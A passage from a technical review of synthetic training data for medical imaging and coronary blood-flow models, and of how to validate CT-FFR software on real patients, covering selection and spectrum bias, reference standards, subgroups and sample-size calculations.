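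The gains were larger for classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows disease. Median accuracy rose by 4.3%, sensitivity by 5.3%, and precision, the share of warnings that are correct, by 7.8%. These figures probably overstate the benefit. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez judged only 60 of the 160 studies to have a low risk of bias, and researchers who add synthetic images and see no gain have less reason to publish. The studies also differed too much for the reviewers to pool them statistically. Since a generative model can't add a disease that is missing from its source scans, most of these gains must be for diseases already in the real data.

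*Synthetic data supports cancer survival model transfer* reports a similar pattern in hospital records. Models trained on artificial colorectal cancer records generally did worse than models trained on the hospital's own patients when applied without adjustment, but they improved in many settings after fine-tuning on hospital data.

The blood-flow neural network in *Rapid prediction of wall shear stress in stenosed coronary arteries* learned from real vessels and from variants whose flow was reversed or changed in speed. In each of five rotations, the researchers trained it on 40 patients and the 440 variants of their vessels, then tested it on the other 10 patients. They were right to divide the data by patient, because shuffling all 600 vessels together would have put reversed copies of training vessels in the test set.

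The variants did widen the training data in one respect, the speed at which blood entered the vessel. This was about 0.13 m/s in the patients, with little variation, and ranged from 0.05 to 0.25 m/s in the variants. It is unclear how much the variants improved the predictions, because the main results don't include a network trained only on the 40 real vessels. The average error was 0.88 Pa on the training vessels and 2.01 Pa on the test patients, so even with 440 variants the network fitted the patients it was trained on much better than new ones.

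The study's headline error of 6% is the 2.01 Pa error divided by a range of about 33 Pa. In a healthy stretch of artery, where wall shear stress is normally 1 to 7 Pa, an error of 2 Pa is at least 29% of the true value. The network's values were too low in the narrowings, where the stress reached 70 Pa, and tended to be too high elsewhere, so the errors again made diseased segments look healthier.

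When the researchers trained the network to minimise the squared error instead of the absolute error, its predictions followed the peaks in the narrowings more closely, although the average error stayed about the same. Squaring gives large errors more weight, and in a mostly healthy vessel the large errors are in the diseased part.

### Simulated X-rays that replaced real ones

SyntheX, a project at Johns Hopkins University, is the strongest evidence that synthetic images can replace real ones in training, not only supplement them. Software that guides surgeons during some operations has to find bones and surgical tools in X-ray images. Cong Gao, the project's lead author, told The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2023) that it is difficult to collect enough of these images for training. The team therefore simulated X-rays from CT scans and varied their appearance at random. On real X-rays of the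 hip, networks trained on the simulated images did about as well as networks trained on a matched set of real ones. Networks trained on a larger simulated set could do better.

The result is convincing because the two training sets showed the same anatomy from the same angles. But SyntheX simulated the X-ray machine and took the anatomy from scans of real people, so its random changes only had to cover differences in appearance, which domain randomisation handles well. A developer whose data lacks coarctations has the opposite problem, because the simulator is adequate but the anatomy is missing.

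Researchers at the FDA have simulated the anatomy as well. T-SYNTH, released by Wiedeman and Sarmakeeva (2025), contains ordinary mammograms and three-dimensional images of the same simulated breasts, with every pixel labelled. In initial results, it showed promise as a supplement to limited data from real patients, a more modest finding than SyntheX's. The FDA's catalogue offers the earlier collection, M-SYNTH, for training as well as for comparing products, so a hospital that tests a tumour detector on M-SYNTH should ask the vendor whether the detector was trained on it.

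Synthetic brain scans can vary widely in appearance without varying in disease. The developers of SynthSeg, a program that outlines brain structures, generated training images from labeled maps of the brain by giving each structure a random brightness and adding random blur and distortion. The images don't look like real scans, but a network trained on them can outline brains from many kinds of scanner without retraining. However, the maps had no label for a stroke, so varying the brightness could not teach the network to identify one, and it had to label damaged tissue as some healthy structure.

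Later programs based on the same method fill this gap by pasting lesion outlines, which had to come from patients, into maps of healthy brains before generating the images. Networks trained this way can also outline stroke damage, including on scans from hospitals whose images were not used in training. The random appearance of the generated images still makes the networks robust to new scanners.

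### Penalising violations of the flow equations

The developer of a flow surrogate can also build the equations of flow into training. Romor and colleagues did so by adding a second term to the error that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\lVert \hat{u}-u\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert} + \beta\,\frac{r(\hat{u})}{\lVert b\rVert^{2}} .$$

The first term is the relative velocity error that ordinary training uses. In the second, $r(\hat{u})$ measures how badly the predicted velocity violates the Navier–Stokes equations, $b$ contains the pressure and acceleration terms of those equations, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight, fixed at 1.

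In a first experiment, applying the penalty throughout training reduced the error slightly when the network trained on 50 aortas and made almost no difference when it trained on 500. Each training step took three to five times as long.

The penalty was more useful at the end of training. Romor and colleagues froze their best network, trained on all 4,560 aortas, and used only the physics term to train a small second network to correct its output. After 10 passes through the data (12.4 hours), the corrected network had a lower test error than the original had after 100 further passes of ordinary training (14.8 hours). In their explanation, an accurate network still makes small physical mistakes, and the equations can be used to find them.

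This penalty can't fill a gap in the training data, because it needs a finished simulation of every shape. The network predicts velocity at a single moment, so the pressure and acceleration have to come from the simulation. Anyone who has simulated a coarctation can just add it to the training set. Romor and colleagues point out that a network predicting pressure and velocity over the whole heartbeat could be checked against the equations without a simulation. They measured all these improvements on the 100 test aortas from the original generator, and did not try the correction on the coarctations and repository aortas, for which the velocity errors were 69% and 183%.

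The equations contain enough information to determine the flow in a new shape. To check their method, Romor and colleagues searched for the velocity that minimised the penalty in one aorta, without using a neural network. The result came within 2% of the simulator's velocity, but each search took between 55 and 98 minutes, even with the pressure supplied.

Physics helped more clearly as an input, when Fossan and colleagues gave their coronary networks an estimate of pressure loss. The estimate takes very little computation for a new vessel and needs no simulation, but it is only as accurate as the formula behind it.

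### Choosing which shapes to simulate

Simulations take a lot of computing time, so active learning methods try to choose the ones that will improve the network most. Romor and colleagues compared seven such methods with random choice. Some picked the shapes on which the network made the largest errors or violated the equations most. One picked the shapes least like those already in the training set. Another ran the network several times with small random changes and picked the shapes on which its answers differed.

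When data was scarce, no method beat random choice. Starting from 100 aortas, Romor and colleagues used each method to choose 100 more. Random choice lowered the test error by about 1 percentage point. Choosing the aortas with the largest errors raised it by 3.6 points, and choosing those with the largest violations of the equations raised it by 5.9. Both methods had selected odd shapes, which made up half of the new training set and from which the network learned little about ordinary ones. When the researchers added 400 aortas to 400, all the methods gave about the same small gain.

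With 2,000 aortas to start from, several methods beat random choice, but there was little room left for improvement. The best method lowered the error by 0.06 percentage points in the third round of additions, compared with roughly 0.01 per round for random choice. Three of the seven methods also need the simulator's result before they can rank a shape, so in practice they would save no simulations.

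All the candidates in these experiments came from the same generator of healthy aortas, so no selection method could have found a coarctation among them. To widen the pool, Romor and colleagues recommend fitting new collections of patients' aortas to their template and adding them to the training data.

The failure of the worst-error method also suggests a risk in adding diseased cases to a small training set. Adding a hundred coarctations to a hundred healthy aortas might improve the network on coarctations but make it worse on healthy aortas. After any repair, the developer should rerun the tests that the old network passed.

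### Realism scores

Training a network is a slow way to find out whether a batch of synthetic cases is any good, so developers often compute a score first. According to Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2026), in *Fréchet radiomic distance (FRD)*, current scores either depend on a chosen task, such as outlining an organ, or compare the general appearance of the images. The best-known score of the second kind is the Fréchet inception distance. A neural network turns every image into a list of numbers, and the score compares the averages and the spreads of these numbers in the real and synthetic sets. For a single number with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

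$$d^2 = (\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{syn}})^2 + (\sigma_{\text{real}}-\sigma_{\text{syn}})^2 ,$$

and a lower value means that the two sets are more alike. The version that Konz and colleagues propose for medical images uses radiomic features, which are measurements of shape, brightness and texture that software extracts from a scan.

Such a score can be better for a data set with the gap than for one where the gap has been filled. Suppose the number is the width of the aorta at its narrowest point, which averages 20 mm in healthy people and 8 mm in coarctation patients, with a standard deviation of 2 mm in each group. If 2% of a hospital's patients have a coarctation, the average over all its patients is 19.76 mm and the standard deviation is 2.61 mm. A synthetic set containing only healthy aortas then scores 0.4, which is close to perfect. If the developer makes 20% of the cases coarctations,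 to give the network enough of them to learn from, the score worsens to 11.4.

OC Academy's *Why Synthetic Radiomics Data Fails Clinical Validation* summarises a study by García-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) that investigated whether realism scores predict better models. They used three generative models to make synthetic radiomic features for 50 public data sets, computed five quality scores, and compared the scores with the change in performance under simulated external validation. Better scores correlated moderately with larger gains across all the results, but not within the results of any one generator.

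This can happen when one generator's data has both higher scores and larger gains than another's. Pooling the results then produces a correlation, even though a higher score doesn't predict a larger gain among batches from the same generator. Assuming that a pattern between groups also holds within each group is called the ecological fallacy. A developer who has settled on a generator therefore can't use the score to tell a useful batch from a useless one. The scores were not much help in choosing the generator either, since picking it by its scores gave worse models than training on real data alone. The study covered only tables of features, so scores for whole images or vessel shapes might do better, but developers shouldn't assume so.

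The generators that Finck and colleagues compared provide a second reason for doubt. Of the three earlier programs for drawing blood vessels, VesselGPT came closest to real anatomy on all three of their main measures of similarity. But 39% of its vessels were near-copies of vessels in its training data, when about 5% would be normal, and copies add no new anatomy however realistic they are.

Expert opinion has limits too. Two neuroradiologists rated real aneurysms and aneurysms from two of the SynVA generators without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 5, the real ones averaged 4.5 and the synthetic ones 4.2 and 4.0. The generator with the higher rating produced a valid shape in only two thirds of attempts, and its aneurysms were less like the real ones in size and shape than the other generator's. When Finck and colleagues pretrained labelling networks on shapes from each generator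 and fine-tuned them on 10% of the real data, the networks' scores were almost identical, at 61.9% and 61.6%.

Other statisticians are more hopeful. A group led from Virginia Tech has published a test that compares synthetic images with real ones by combining statistics with topology, the study of features such as connected pieces and holes. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026), the group tried the test on synthetic and real mammograms in a comparison of radiation doses, and is discussing with the FDA how to adapt it for reviewing devices. The group wants trials with synthetic images to reach the same conclusions as trials with patients would. William & Mary's *Making medical images make sense* (2025) describes an earlier, similar test that found systematic differences between synthetic and real scans.

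The Virginia Tech test and the findings of García-Hidalgo and colleagues are compatible because they concern different uses of synthetic data. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) distinguishes synthetic data that replaces a real data set from synthetic data that enlarges a training set. Replacement data has to resemble the patients it replaces, so a test of resemblance is appropriate if the real images used for comparison include the diseases the trial is about. Data added to a training set has to improve the model, and the coarctation example shows that it may do so by being unlike the average patient.

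Checking individual images is more useful for training data. At the FDA, Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues (2025) developed a method that detects distorted anatomy in generated images, so that a developer can discard an image of a breast with an impossible outline and keep the rest. The method can't show that the remaining images will improve a model.

To find that out, the developer has to train the network twice, with and without the synthetic cases, and compare the two versions on real patients with the disease. Both versions should get the same amount of training, because repetition explained much of the gain in the SynVA experiment. For coarctation, this means finding patients with the condition, even if there are only a few dozen, and keeping some of them out of the training data.

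## Testing on real patients: whom to include and what to compare with

Patients with a disease that the training data lacked are hard to find, and most patient studies of blood-flow models have not included them. A study meant to support clinical use has to compare the model's output with a measurement in the same patients. These patients should resemble those the hospital would use the model for, and there should be enough with each disease missing from the training data to give a separate result. Some of the scans should come from other hospitals and other makes of scanner. Scans the model cannot process have to count in the results, and the model has to improve on what doctors already do.

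The cFFR model is a good test case because researchers have tried it on patients many times since Siemens published the method in 2016. It was trained on artificial coronary trees, so these studies cannot have the common flaw of testing a model on patients from its training data.

### A test that could not find the gap

One hospital's study of cFFR began with 156 consecutive patients who had both a CT scan and a wire measurement between 2013 and 2017. The researchers excluded 51 of them: 16 with a measured artery narrowed by more than 80%, 12 with a narrowing in the left main artery, 11 with a stent, 7 with a complete blockage and 5 with blurred scans. None of the remaining 105 had a coronary aneurysm or an artery arising from the wrong place. The artery trees used for training also lacked aneurysms, misplaced arteries and stents. The study therefore left out the patients most likely to reveal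 the effects of those omissions, and enrolling many more people under the same rules would not have added them.

The 105 patients had 117 narrowings, and the wire measured an FFR of 0.80 or less in 36. The software flagged 22 of those, a sensitivity of 61%, and cleared 74 of the other 81, a specificity of 91%. The developers' test had found a sensitivity of 81.6% and a specificity of 83.9%. Because only 36 narrowings had an FFR of 0.80 or less, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is wide, from 44% to 78%.

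The mean estimate and the mean wire measurement were both 0.82, so comparing averages would not have revealed that the software missed 14 of the 36 significant narrowings. Of the 22 narrowings with an estimate between 0.81 and 0.83, eight were significant. A doctor who sends a patient home based on an estimate of 0.82 therefore takes a considerable risk.

The researchers blame gaps in the training trees for the errors on long and diffuse lesions. Such lesions account for 11 of the 21 errors, which is only weak evidence for this explanation. Long lesions may have been common in these patients, and calculating their error rate would also require knowing how many the software got right.

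It was reasonable to leave out the blockages and the tightest narrowings, because a doctor who sees one on a scan doesn't need software to call it serious. Excluding them makes the sensitivity lower than it would be across all patients, since they are the easiest cases to flag. But the software is supposed to help with borderline narrowings, and for those 61% is the more relevant figure.

### Who gets a pressure wire

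Selection bias arises when the people in a study differ systematically from those the result will be applied to. It is hard to avoid here because doctors thread a wire into an artery only when there is a clinical reason. The hospital study mentioned earlier started with 52,600 scanned patients and ended with 180. Of the original group, 50,412 never had catheter angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries through a catheter, and another 2,039 had it without a wire measurement. (The published exclusions would leave 120 patients, so at least one of the counts is wrong.) Doctors there rarely used the wire for narrowings below 50%, so the study provides almost no evidence about how often cFFR raises a false alarm in people with mild disease.

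The choice of patients can distort the scores. Suppose 1,000 arteries include 100 with a significant narrowing, and the software has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. It flags 80 diseased arteries and 90 healthy ones. Doctors don't see its answers, but they order a wire measurement for arteries that look tight on the scan, which are mostly the ones the software flags. Say they measure 80% of the flagged arteries and 10% of the others.

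| | All 1,000 arteries | Arteries measured with a wire |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged | 80 | 64 |
| Diseased and missed | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy and flagged | 90 | 72 |
| Healthy and cleared | 810 | 81 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 97% |
| Specificity | 90% | 53% |

The researchers would publish 97% and 53%, and both figures would be wrong for the hospital's patients. The study would include almost none of the missed cases, because those arteries looked harmless and nobody measured them.

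A prospective study can reduce the problem by deciding in advance who will have the measurement. *CT Myocardial Perfusion and CT-FFR versus Invasive FFR for Hemodynamic Relevance* (2024) describes 105 people with chest pain at nine centres, all already referred for catheter angiography. Everyone therefore had the invasive examination, whatever the software's estimate. Some selection remains, because doctors refer people for angiography when they suspect disease, and 49 of the 105 had a significant narrowing. Measuring a random sample of people with reassuring scans would reduce it further, but would expose them to the risks of a catheter purely for research. A later scan or a few years of follow-up could partly replace the catheter measurement in these people.

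### The mix of mild and severe disease

The share of borderline cases in a study also affects the accuracy it measures, an effect that epidemiologists call spectrum bias. In the study of 180 patients, cFFR was right for 34 of the 55 narrowings (61.8%) that it placed between 0.70 and 0.79, and for about 90% of the other 153. At those rates, its accuracy would be about 76% in a hospital where half of the estimates fall in that range and 87% where only a tenth do.

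*Clinical Impact of CT-Based FFR in Everyday Cardiology* cites pooled data on 908 narrowings that show a similar pattern. Estimates above 0.90 agreed with the wire measurement 97.9% of the time, and estimates of 0.60 or less agreed 86.4% of the time. To be 95% certain of a result, a doctor would need an estimate above 0.93 or below 0.53, and many of the patients for whom the test matters have estimates between those values.

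The cFFR studies vary as much as this suggests. Coenen, Kim and colleagues (2018) report the largest in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Machine-Learning Approach*, with 351 patients and 525 vessels from the MACHINE consortium's five centres in Europe, Asia and the United States. Lucian Itu, who led the development of the method at Siemens, is a co-author, so the study is not fully independent. Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected the consortium's figures and those of other groups in a review, *Coronary Computed Tomography Angiography-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve*. The table lists them alongside the first hospital study, counting each vessel separately.

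| Patients | Software version | Vessels | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105, one hospital | 3.0 | 117 | 61% | 91% | 82% |
| 72, one hospital | 3.0 | 127 | 83% | 63% | 72% |
| 136, several hospitals | 3.0 | 183 | 84% | 94% | 90% |
| 351, five centres | 2.1 | 525 | 81% | 76% | 78% |
| 105, nine centres | 3.2 | 271 | 86% | 91% | 90% |

Three of the studies used the same version of the software, and its specificity ranged from 63% to 94%. The studies included too many vessels for chance to plausibly explain this gap. Differences in the patients, the scanners and the people who traced the arteries could all have contributed, but the published percentages don't show how much each did. A vendor who quotes only the 90% figure leaves out this variation between studies.

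*Comparative diagnostic performance and stability of deep learning- and CFD-based CT-FFR* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the most extreme patient mix. The study tested two commercial Chinese programs, one based on a neural network and the other on flow simulation, in 220 patients from two hospitals. Of these, 186 had an FFR of 0.80 or less, so calling every patient diseased would have been correct 85% of the time. The neural network had a sensitivity of 91.7% and a specificity of 59.3%, with an overall accuracy of 81.0% per vessel.

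Suppose a hospital used that network on 1,000 vessels, 300 of them with a significant narrowing, which is close to the proportion in the first cFFR study. The network would flag 275 of the 300, but also 285 of the 700 others. More than half of its warnings would be false, and its accuracy would fall to 69%, even though its sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

Zhou and colleagues also report that the network classified 86.4% of the borderline vessels correctly. But they defined "borderline" as a wire measurement between 0.75 and 0.80, so every vessel in the group was diseased. The figure therefore reflects missed disease but not false alarms. In these vessels, the network's estimates averaged 0.686, while the wire measurements averaged 0.774. A network that reads 0.09 too low will classify most borderline vessels correctly, but it will also put healthy vessels measuring 0.85 below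 the 0.80 threshold. The network's low specificity is consistent with this bias.

### Choosing the reference standard

FFR measured with a wire is the usual reference standard for CT-FFR, but cardiologists also use a second wire measurement, the instantaneous wave-free ratio (iFR). It compares the two pressures while the heart is at rest, during part of the phase in which the heart relaxes, and so needs no drug. A value of 0.89 or less counts as significant. In *Diagnostic performance of a coronary CT angiography-based deep learning model*, Peters, Symons and colleagues (2025) had both measurements for 140 vessels. The two measurements disagreed about whether the narrowing was significant in 16 vessels (11%), so a model that reproduced FFR perfectly would have agreed with iFR in only 89% of these vessels. A hospital that bases treatment on iFR needs a study that compares the model with iFR,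 because a study that pools iFR and FFR will not show clearly how well the model agrees with either one.

Some researchers use a scan as the reference instead. *Stable patients with suspected myocardial ischemia* compares a machine-learning CT-FFR with stress MRI, which shows how much blood reaches the heart muscle while a drug widens the heart's vessels or makes the heart beat harder. The wire measures pressure inside the artery and CT-FFR estimates it, while MRI shows the blood supply to the muscle beyond, which also depends on the smallest vessels. In the study's 141 patients, CT-FFR had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 90%, but MRI confirmed only 56% of its warnings. These percentages correspond to 27 warnings, 15 of them confirmed, in a group where about 17 people had disease on MRI. Some of the 12 unconfirmed warnings may be errors, and others may come from patients with a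 real pressure drop whose muscle still receives enough blood. This design can't distinguish the two.

A third approach combines the wire measurement with the appearance of the artery. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the nine-centre study counted a narrowing as significant if its FFR was 0.80 or less or if it blocked more than 90% of the artery. *A stepwise strategy integrating dynamic stress CT myocardial perfusion* describes a similar rule that also counts narrowings below 30% as harmless without a measurement. These rules reduce selection bias by keeping patients whose arteries no cardiologist would measure, but they also raise the accuracy by adding easy cases at both ends. Researchers can report the combined result and, separately, the result for the arteries they measured.

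### What the person at the workstation knows

CT-FFR software relies on a person to check the outline of the artery and correct it by hand. Someone who knows the wire measurement can easily make a small correction that moves the software's result toward it, even unintentionally. The two radiologists in the first cFFR study did not know the measured values, but they knew exactly where the wire had been and read the software's value at that spot. In ordinary use, a radiologist has to choose the spot, and the choice can change the result by 0.05.

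In the study of 180 patients, two radiologists ran the software without knowing the wire results, and the researchers used the mean of their two estimates. Averaging two independent readings cuts the random part of the tracing error by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, from about 0.044 to 0.031 using the figures in the error budget. A hospital with one radiologist per scan won't get this reduction.

It also matters who runs the software. In *A stepwise strategy integrating dynamic stress CT myocardial perfusion*, the vendor's own laboratory computed the estimates without knowing the wire results. The treating doctors did not know the estimates, so the software could not influence who had a wire measurement. This blinding was sound, but the study tested the program as run by its vendor. The nine-centre study used independent laboratories for the analysis, which is closer to what a buyer needs.

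Peters and colleagues show how much human checking can improve a program's accuracy. Their program was right for 83% of the vessels when a senior radiologist had checked the line traced along the middle of the artery, and for 79% when a trainee had. Without a check, accuracy fell to 61%, mostly because of false alarms. A hospital that plans to run such a program overnight without this check should not rely on the 83% figure.

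### Other scanners, calcium, and men and women

The first cFFR study used one type of scanner, so it could not show how the software performs on others. Studies from several hospitals can show this if their researchers compare the sites carefully. Peters and colleagues used a Canon scanner at one Belgian hospital and a Siemens scanner at another, and found no significant effect of the scanner on errors. But their confidence interval for the ratio of the odds of an error on the two scanners runs from 0.27 to 1.27, so there could still be a large difference.

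Zhou and colleagues also describe their results as stable across centres. The neural network scored 0.93 (interval 0.91 to 0.96) at one hospital and 0.87 (0.82 to 0.91) at the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The intervals barely touch, which is hard to reconcile with the report of no significant difference. Both hospitals used Siemens scanners.

Calcium in the artery wall looks larger on a CT scan than it is, which makes the artery look narrower. The evidence conflicts on how much this affects CT-FFR. Yi and colleagues report that the accuracy of machine-learning CT-FFR declines steadily as the calcium increases. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of coronary calcification on diagnostic performance of machine learning–based CT-FFR*, found no such decline in a Chinese study of 442 patients and 544 vessels. In 344 calcified lesions, the sensitivity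 was 84% and the specificity 94%, with no significant difference between levels of calcium.

Peters and colleagues estimated that each additional point on the Agatston score, the standard measure of coronary calcium, multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.002, which more than doubles the odds over 400 points. Their patients had a median score of 357, while the median in the study by Zhou and colleagues was below 3. A hospital with many elderly patients, who tend to have more calcium, will therefore learn little about its effect from the second study. The hospital should ask for results by level of calcium and compare those levels with its own records.

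Subgroup results are easy to misread when one group is small. AuntMinnie reported an analysis of the MACHINE data in which the cFFR algorithm beat visual reading of the scans in men but not in women. The software scored 0.83 in both sexes, while visual reading scored 0.76 in men and 0.74 in women, so the improvement was, if anything, larger in women. It was statistically significant only in men because the data included 258 men and 93 women. The study had too few women to settle the question, and a hospital should ask for data on a larger group of women before it concludes that the software works worse, or equally well, in them.

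### Patients with the omitted diseases

A rare disease has little effect on a model's overall score, so researchers have to deliberately recruit patients who have it and report the model's results for them separately.

Myocardial bridges show how this could work, but the evidence is limited. The program that generated cFFR's training trees had no setting for bridges. The first hospital study used scans from the relaxed phase of the heartbeat, when the heart muscle is not squeezing the artery, so the artery shape given to the network may have shown little sign of the bridge. Two of that study's 21 errors involved a bridge.

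Researchers have since applied cFFR to 120 patients with a bridge in the main artery at the front of the heart and to 41 people for comparison. Comparing the groups can show whether the software gives lower values to people with bridges, but checking whether those values are right requires measuring pressure with a wire inside the artery. *Sex differences in CT-FFR of myocardial bridging with or without atherosclerosis* (2026) links longer bridges to abnormal estimates, more strongly in women, but such a link could appear even if the estimates were badly wrong.

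A measured reference is feasible in these patients. *A novel CT score to predict the functional significance* draws on 285 people with a bridge who had a CT scan and a wire measurement. It develops a score from the anatomy of the bridge in 200 of them and tests it in the other 85. Running a CT-FFR program on scans like these would answer the question directly. Yi and colleagues still list bridges and previously treated arteries among the conditions for which the evidence is insufficient.

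*Rationale and design of a multicenter, prospective, diagnostic clinical study*, a 2026 protocol, describes a suitable study for stents, which will test a deep-learning CT-FFR in arteries that have narrowed again inside a stent. The study recruits the patients whom the first cFFR study excluded. Coronary aneurysms are rarer, so a single hospital is unlikely to have enough patients, and several would have to pool their cases.

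### Models that learned from measured pressures

Developers can avoid the simulator's assumptions by training on FFR that cardiologists measured in patients with a wire. CorEx, the program that Peters and colleagues tested, learned from CT scans labelled with these measurements. A radiologist's workstation straightens the artery along its centre line and produces nine images of it, taken at 40° intervals around it. A neural network uses these images to predict whether the FFR is above 0.80. Other networks within the program estimate the calcium, the degree of narrowing and the image quality, and their output feeds into the prediction.

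Measured labels include the patient's actual response to the drug, while simulated labels rely on an assumed response. But training on measured labels also introduces the selection bias described above, because only patients whose doctors ordered a wire measurement have a label. A disease that is rare among those patients will also be rare in the training data.

In 224 vessels with a measured FFR, CorEx had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82% after a senior radiologist's check. Its overall accuracy was 83%, slightly higher than the 78% that Coenen and colleagues found for cFFR, but the patients were different, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of training is better. Peters and colleagues warn that the program may be of little use for diffuse disease. Diffuse lesions also accounted for about half of the errors in the first cFFR study, which suggests that gaps in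 the simulated trees are not the only cause.

*Assessment of Fractional Flow Reserve from Coronary CT Angiography* (Lanzafame, Gulli and colleagues, 2026) tested the same program at two Italian hospitals and reported that it was right for 56 of 60 patients, or 93%. The study had started with 96 patients but excluded nine with a stent or a bypass, 15 with very heavy calcium and 12 with unreadable scans. If the 27 patients with heavy calcium or unreadable scans are counted as people for whom the program gave no usable answer, it was right for 56 of 87, or 64%.

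Both percentages are correct. A doctor can use the 93% to judge how far to trust a result the program has produced, and a hospital can use the 64% to estimate how many of its patients will get a correct result. The patients were also unusually ill. By the program's grading, 39 of the 60 fell into the two most severe categories, and only 24 of the 180 vessels had a moderate narrowing. The program was right for 20 of those 24.

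Peters and colleagues also left out 17 patients with unreadable scans, about one in 17 of those who otherwise qualified. By contrast, Yi and colleagues cite a fully automated Chinese system that rejected one scan in 464. A low rejection rate is an advantage only if the system is also accurate on the poor scans that another program would have rejected.

Other models fall in the same range or below it. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Fractional Flow Reserve Assessment* describes a fully automatic network that estimated each patient's lowest FFR from the whole scan and reached 76% accuracy. Researchers also continue to train models on simulated data. *Review in coronary functional evaluation methods* describes a network trained on 13,000 synthetic coronary trees, whose estimates agreed well with wire measurements in 180 patients.

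The most recent comparison, published by Zhou and colleagues in July 2026, has the advantage of running both programs on the same patients. The neural network was right for 81.0% of the vessels and the flow simulation for 82.3%. The vendor does not disclose what data the network's FFR estimates were trained on, so a hospital cannot draw up a coverage table for it. The published percentages fit 554 results better than 277, which suggests that the researchers counted each vessel twice, once for each of two phases of the heartbeat. If so, the study's confidence intervals are too narrow. Across the recent studies, CT-FFR was right for roughly four vessels in five on readable scans in selected patients, whether the program learned from simulations or from measurements.

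### Better than what doctors already do

A program's accuracy is useful only if it beats the alternative, and a weak alternative can make almost any program look good. Coenen and colleagues compared cFFR software with a visual reading of the scan. The software was right for 78% of the vessels and visual reading for 58%. Visual reading is a weak comparison because it flags most narrowings of 50% or more and so raises many false alarms. Per patient, adding the software raised accuracy from 71% to 85%, and it cleared 62 of the 85 patients whom visual reading had wrongly flagged.

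The first cFFR study used a stronger comparison. Its radiologists combined the degree of narrowing with a simple score for how much heart muscle the artery supplies, which they estimated by judging the lengths of the branches. This method was right for 79% of the narrowings and the software for 82%. On the scale from 0.5 to 1, they scored 0.85 and 0.86. The software took 18 minutes per patient on average. A hospital that can train its radiologists to use the score may get most of the benefit without buying the software.

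In the study of 180 patients, a similar measure was more accurate than cFFR in the range where the software was weakest. The measure was the share of heart muscle that the artery supplies, divided by the artery's narrowest diameter. Of the 55 narrowings with a cFFR estimate between 0.70 and 0.79, it classified 44 correctly, compared with 34 for cFFR. However, the researchers chose the measure's cut-off using the same patients, which makes it look more accurate than it is, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

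The nine-centre study gives the clearest picture of what a hospital would gain and lose. Among its 105 participants, 49 had a significant narrowing and 56 did not. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| | CT scan alone | CT scan with CT-FFR |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients flagged, of 49 | 46 | 44 |
| Healthy patients cleared, of 56 | 30 | 43 |

CT-FFR would have spared 13 more healthy people a catheter but missed two more people who had disease. The difference of two could easily be due to chance, and most cardiologists would probably accept the trade-off, but the hospital should be aware of it when deciding. Adding a CT scan of the blood supply to the heart muscle raised the number of healthy people cleared to 49, but required more radiation and another injection of contrast dye.

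An accurate model may still not benefit patients. The European Society of Radiology's *Impact of machine-learning CT-derived fractional flow reserve* summarises an analysis of how machine-learning CT-FFR might have changed the care of patients with narrowed arteries in the CRESCENT trials. The researchers concluded that it could make diagnosis more efficient, but no doctor had acted on the estimates. Trials in which doctors did act on CT-FFR, mostly with other software, have given mixed results. Yi and colleagues cite a Chinese study in which it lowered the rate of catheter angiography within 90 days by 19.4%, and a British trial, FORECAST, in which it reduced referrals for angiography but made no significant difference to costs or to patients' health. In another British study, at several hospitals, costs went up because more patients had invasive procedures.

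## How many patients, and what result to demand

Most of the cFFR studies used whichever patients had already had a wire measurement and reported the resulting percentages. A hospital deciding whether to accept a model needs to choose, before testing, how many patients with each disease to include and what result counts as a pass. Someone who sets the pass mark after seeing the data can nearly always find one that the model meets.

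### What an average hides

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have an aneurysm. The model is right for 95% of the patients without an aneurysm (931 of 980) and 40% of those with one (8 of 20), so its overall accuracy is 93.9%. A model that was right for 95% of both groups would score 95.0%. This 1.1-point difference is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 1.5 points either way with 1,000 patients. The overall scores therefore can't distinguish the two models, although the first is wrong for 12 of the 20 aneurysm patients.

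*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* describes the extreme case, in which a model gives every patient the most common answer. A program that reported "no aneurysm" for all 1,000 patients would be right 98% of the time but miss every aneurysm. Each row of the coverage table therefore needs its own pass mark and enough patients to test whether the model meets it.

### The interval around a result

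If a model is right for a proportion $\hat{p}$ of $n$ patients, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{n}} .$$

Intervals calculated this way contain the true proportion in about 95% of studies. The first cFFR study had 36 diseased vessels, of which the software flagged 22, so $\hat{p}$ is 0.611 and the square root is 0.081. The interval runs from 45% to 77%, slightly narrower than the published one, so the software might miss anywhere from about a quarter to more than half of the significant narrowings.

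The $n$ in this calculation is the 36 diseased vessels, not all 117 vessels in the study. Adding healthy people would not make the sensitivity estimate more precise. Because the width of the interval is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, halving it takes four times as many diseased vessels.

As a general target, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, suggest an interval no wider than 0.1, or five points either way. For an expected sensitivity of 90%, that takes

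$$n = 0.9 \times 0.1 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 139$$

diseased patients. Dividing by the share of patients who have the disease gives the size of the whole study: about 460 people if 30% have it, and 13,800 if 1% do.

A hospital may also want to know the positive predictive value, the share of the model's warnings that are correct. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and 30% of the patients have the disease, the positive predictive value is 79%. By the formulas of Whittle and colleagues, estimating it to within five percentage points takes 739 patients, compared with 198 for specificity. The study needs enough patients for whichever of the three measures requires the most.

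### Showing that a model rarely misses

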